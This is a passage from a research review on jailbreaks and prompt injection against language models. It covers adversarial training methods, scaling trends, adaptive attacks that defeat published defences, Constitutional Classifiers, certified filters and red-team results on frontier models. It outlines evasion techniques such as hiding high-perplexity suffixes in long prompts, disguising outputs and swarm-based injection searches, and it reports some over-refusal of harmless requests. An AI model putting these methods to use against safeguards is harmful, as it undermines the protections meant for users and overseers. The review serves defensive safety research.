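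*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explained why varied phrasing matters. A model may resist an optimized suffix but comply with the same request in the past tense or in another language. In terms of the min-max formula, most work on language models had improved the search for the worst case around each training example, but the examples covered only a small part of what people might write.

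Hu and colleagues' remedy starts with harmful replies and generates requests that would naturally lead to them, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and ran embedding training on those. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. They also proved a bound on the gap between the loss on generated requests and the loss on real ones, but how tight the bound is depends on the generator's accuracy, which the proof assumes.

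In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead changed how much each attack counts. Their method, WARDEN, adds to existing embedding training and replaces the average loss over n attacks with a quantity built around

τ · log[(1/n) · Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ)]

Here Lᵢ is the loss on attack i. The result is near the ordinary average when τ is large and approaches the largest single loss when τ is small. For example, if four attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, and each attack has a quarter of the influence on training. With τ = 1, the formula gives about 3.7, and the hardest attack has about 95% of the influence. WARDEN adjusts τ during training because too much weight on a few hard cases makes the model less robust overall.

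WARDEN's benefits and drawbacks varied by model. On Mistral, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless commands answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr, it lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Zephyr lowered the success rate from 1.25% to zero without reducing the share answered. None of these averages includes PAIR, TAP or persuasive rewording, the three attacks that worked best against CAT in the test by Dékány and colleagues. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard attacks does not guarantee protection against very different ones.

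*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026) further reduces the computing resources needed for latent adversarial training by updating only a small add-on to the model and computing attacks on a reduced copy that keeps the most important neurons. Its tests so far cover only language models used as classifiers, not models that write open-ended replies.

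### Does scale favour the defender?

Almost all these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but size alone does not appear to make models much easier to defend. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness to jailbreaks. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training data and methods matter more. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found, across seven models, that size did not predict robustness, and that the ranking of models depended on how success was scored.

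Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a far wider range of sizes, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. To compare the models fairly, they turned most of them into classifiers. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Before any adversarial training, larger classifiers were often, but not always, more robust. On the spam task, some Pythia models were easier to attack than others a fiftieth of their size.

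The exception was a test of refusals, in which larger Qwen2.5 chat models consistently resisted attacks better. The Qwen2.5 models started at 0.5 billion parameters and HarmBench's at 7 billion, and the two size ranges barely overlap, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Howe and colleagues attribute their trend to the chat models' safety training, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

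They saw the same effect when they trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they added 200 new attacks to a growing pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that doubling the defender's computation less than doubles what the attacker needs. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker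 would therefore succeed more than 2% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the defender also has to run the attack to find useful training examples, and this search takes longer as the model improves.

Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome a given amount of training. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers, and the two amounts of compute are not directly comparable, since the defender's training covers every input while the attacker's figure is for a single one. Training on embeddings or activations, which takes less compute and which Howe and colleagues did not test, could also change the slopes.

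The forecast also assumes that the attacker uses the same kind of attack as in training. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers only against attacks that add tokens at the end of the text. When they inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the start, no model was reliably protected.

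## Can a language model be made robust in the worst case?

No published method guarantees that a general-purpose language model will avoid harmful replies on every input. Developers have made successful attacks slower and rarer, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

Let S be the set of inputs that the threat model allows, and let r(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to input x. Then

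worst-case risk = max over x in S of r(x)

Average risk weights each input by how often people send it. If one prompt in a billion always defeats a model and the rest never do, the average risk is one in a billion, but the worst-case risk is 1.

### How text differs from images

Image researchers usually keep S small by limiting how far each colour value can move, because larger changes can alter the correct label. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so S contains every string the model can read. The defender has to handle far more inputs, but only has to keep certain content from appearing, not answer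 every input correctly.

Attackers cannot search text as smoothly as images, which slows them down but also leaves defenders without a good estimate of the worst case. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to find a maximum loss they could train against, and nobody has an equally reliable method for text. Simple algorithms attack image classifiers better than any person can, but when Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, skilled people still found better attacks on language models than algorithms did.

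A GCG suffix is at least easy to see, unlike the noise added to the panda. A filter can measure the perplexity of a text, which is high when a language model finds the tokens improbable:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A meaningless suffix might have a perplexity of 10,000. A long prompt can hide such a suffix, because 180 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 20 followed by 20 tokens at 10,000 give only about 37 overall, so a filter works better on short stretches of text. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that perplexity filters caught GCG suffixes, and that it was hard to use GCG to find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. But these filters also block some harmless prompts, and they don't stop jailbreaks in ordinary English, such as those written by people or generated by attacks like PAIR.

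### The case for pessimism

Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that a decade of work had not solved the problem of adversarial examples in image models, and that language models might be vulnerable for the same underlying reasons.

Rando and colleagues think the problem has since become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Image researchers could count wrong labels, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers use another language model to judge the replies. That judge makes mistakes and may also be fooled by an attack. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same attacks. Image researchers also built adversarial training and mathematical guarantees on a bounded set of inputs, which defenders of language models don't have. And since companies update their models without notice, outsiders often cannot repeat a test.

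The difficulty of defining a jailbreak has practical consequences. In June 2026 a researcher presented what appeared to be jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company has acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and has drafted a scale for cybersecurity. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, so its rating can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. A jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

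In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined whether defences for language models were repeating the history of image defences. They chose twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The developers of these defences had usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks or with a generic search. Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence and allowed it far more computation. Their attacks proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best and revised them. For some defences they trained a language model by trial and error to write the attacks, and for others they used a language model to guide a search. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

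Circuit breakers, a training method that Zou and other colleagues published in 2024, failed against attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which reached a 100% success rate on requests from HarmBench. The method changes a model's internal activations during harmful replies and keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original. The change is meant to make a harmful reply break down even after it has begun, so that an attack cannot succeed just by getting the model to open with an agreeing phrase.

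They tested ten of the other defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore such instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the adaptive search. PIGuard, a detector that screens the data, limited the search to a 71% success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

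These results leave open how well adversarial training can work, because the twelve defences did not include R2D2 or any of the methods that perturb embeddings or activations. Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences that failed with early image defences, which were also trained on fixed or weak attacks instead of new attacks computed during training.

They also compared people with the automated search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. People broke all 29, and the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours people, because many participants could try each scenario and only one had to succeed. Of the three participants who attempted every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

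### The case for optimism

Optimists answer that a defender who can recognize forbidden content in the output doesn't need to understand every input. Rando and colleagues object that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts, and that detectors for adversarial images also seemed promising until someone attacked them. Still, the best results so far come from separate classifiers that monitor the conversation.

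In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first version. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate examples of each. They used these examples to train one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop a reply partway through. They were mainly concerned about a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon.

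Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

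In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found further weaknesses in that design. Some attacks disguised the reply so that it looked harmless without the request. The new classifier therefore reads both together. To save computation, the final system first applies a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's activations, and sends only the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to the larger classifier. The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

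| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Added computation, relative to the first design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and attackers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of trying. The gain in robustness is less certain than the savings, because at the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that generates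 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that disguise the output affected Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science test. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

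Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether giving models more time to reason makes them more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Many attacks succeeded less often, and in some cases almost never, as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. Longer reasoning helped less when it was unclear whether the rules allowed a request. Attackers could also sometimes get a model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

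### Is a higher cost enough?

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that defenders should try to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can use, instead of aiming for perfect robustness. Security engineers often judge a system by the computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this standard to small open models by measuring how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

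For GCG, the amount was 20 times as high on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion one, but for an attack that applies ready-made jailbreak templates, it was only 2.8 times as high. The smaller increase matters more because an attacker can choose whichever method requires less. Safety training can also lower one attack's success rate while raising another's. PAIR's success rate was 98% on the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B and 75% on a version with additional safety training, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

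Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack, but they see the progress mainly in the average case. An attack that works once in 1,000 independent tries has a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

of working at least once in 1,000 tries, and about 95% in 3,000. A program can make that many attempts cheaply. Real attempts are not fully independent, however, since a model that has refused many versions of one idea may keep refusing it. Developers can also limit the number of tries. If they blocked the attacker after 20, the probability in this example would be only 2%. This protection depends on noticing the attempts, and it disappears when the attacker can run the model on their own computer.

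### What can be proved

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only within its assumptions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) gives such a guarantee for suffixes of limited length. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request by itself and an attacker appends at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whatever the suffix contains.

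For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, this takes 21 checks. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee detection of more than 90% of their harmful prompts. The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. In a prompt of 100 tokens, there are 1,810 ways to remove one continuous block of up to 20 tokens, and more than 10²⁰ ways to remove 20 scattered ones. Each check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter were wrong 1% of the time and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts tend to coincide, so the real increase should be smaller.

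The guarantee also depends entirely on the filter recognizing the original request. An attacker can get past the defence without contradicting the theorem by rewording the request until the filter misses it.

Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved a negative result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. In a simplified version, suppose that each sentence is k times as likely under the bad component. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of bad behaviour after n sentences:

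odds = α/(1 − α) · kⁿ

If α is one in a million and k is 4, the odds are about even after 10 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad component after 15. If training made that component a million times weaker, reaching the same odds would take ten more sentences. So when training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, the prompt needed to produce it gets longer but still exists.

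The theorem assumes that the model divides into components in this way, that successive sentences keep distinguishing these components, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. How well real models meet these assumptions is uncertain. The theorem also does not establish how hard the prompt is to find, and it does not apply to a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the reply.

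Stronger guarantees are possible against some prompt injections. Some systems make an agent plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside data, so instructions hidden in the data cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and they do not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

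### Leading models in late 2026

The effort needed to jailbreak a leading model has grown from a low starting point. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a December 2025 report for UK AISI, found that every frontier model was still vulnerable. For some models, the time needed for a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the improvement to work on safeguards rather than to more capable models.

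UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5 when it was released in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the AISI testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend the jailbreak to multi-step tasks. Trajectory Labs spent five days getting Claude Opus 4.8, with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

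Automated attacks can find jailbreaks without an expert. For *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026), the Italian research institute AI4I ran four kinds of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. But Franco still counted 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, found within the first one or two rounds of refinement. Some of these replies may answer the same request, so the counts do not give a success rate per request.

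The best recent evidence on prompt injection comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in November. In each of 100 scenarios, up to 16 copies of an attacking model shared notes while searching for text that would make an agent take an unrelated action. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

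| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much more robust than the other models. But if Kurakin and colleagues had used only the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 tries, they would have recorded no failures. With the stronger attacker, the first 150 tries broke 13 scenarios and the remaining tries broke another 21, so the attack's success rate showed no sign of levelling off.

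These figures probably overstate the danger to users of Google's products. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and the target actions were mostly harmless, which made them harder to recognise as attacks. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Attacks that people wrote for an earlier public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is progress against known attacks, but the competitors had not adapted them to the newer models.
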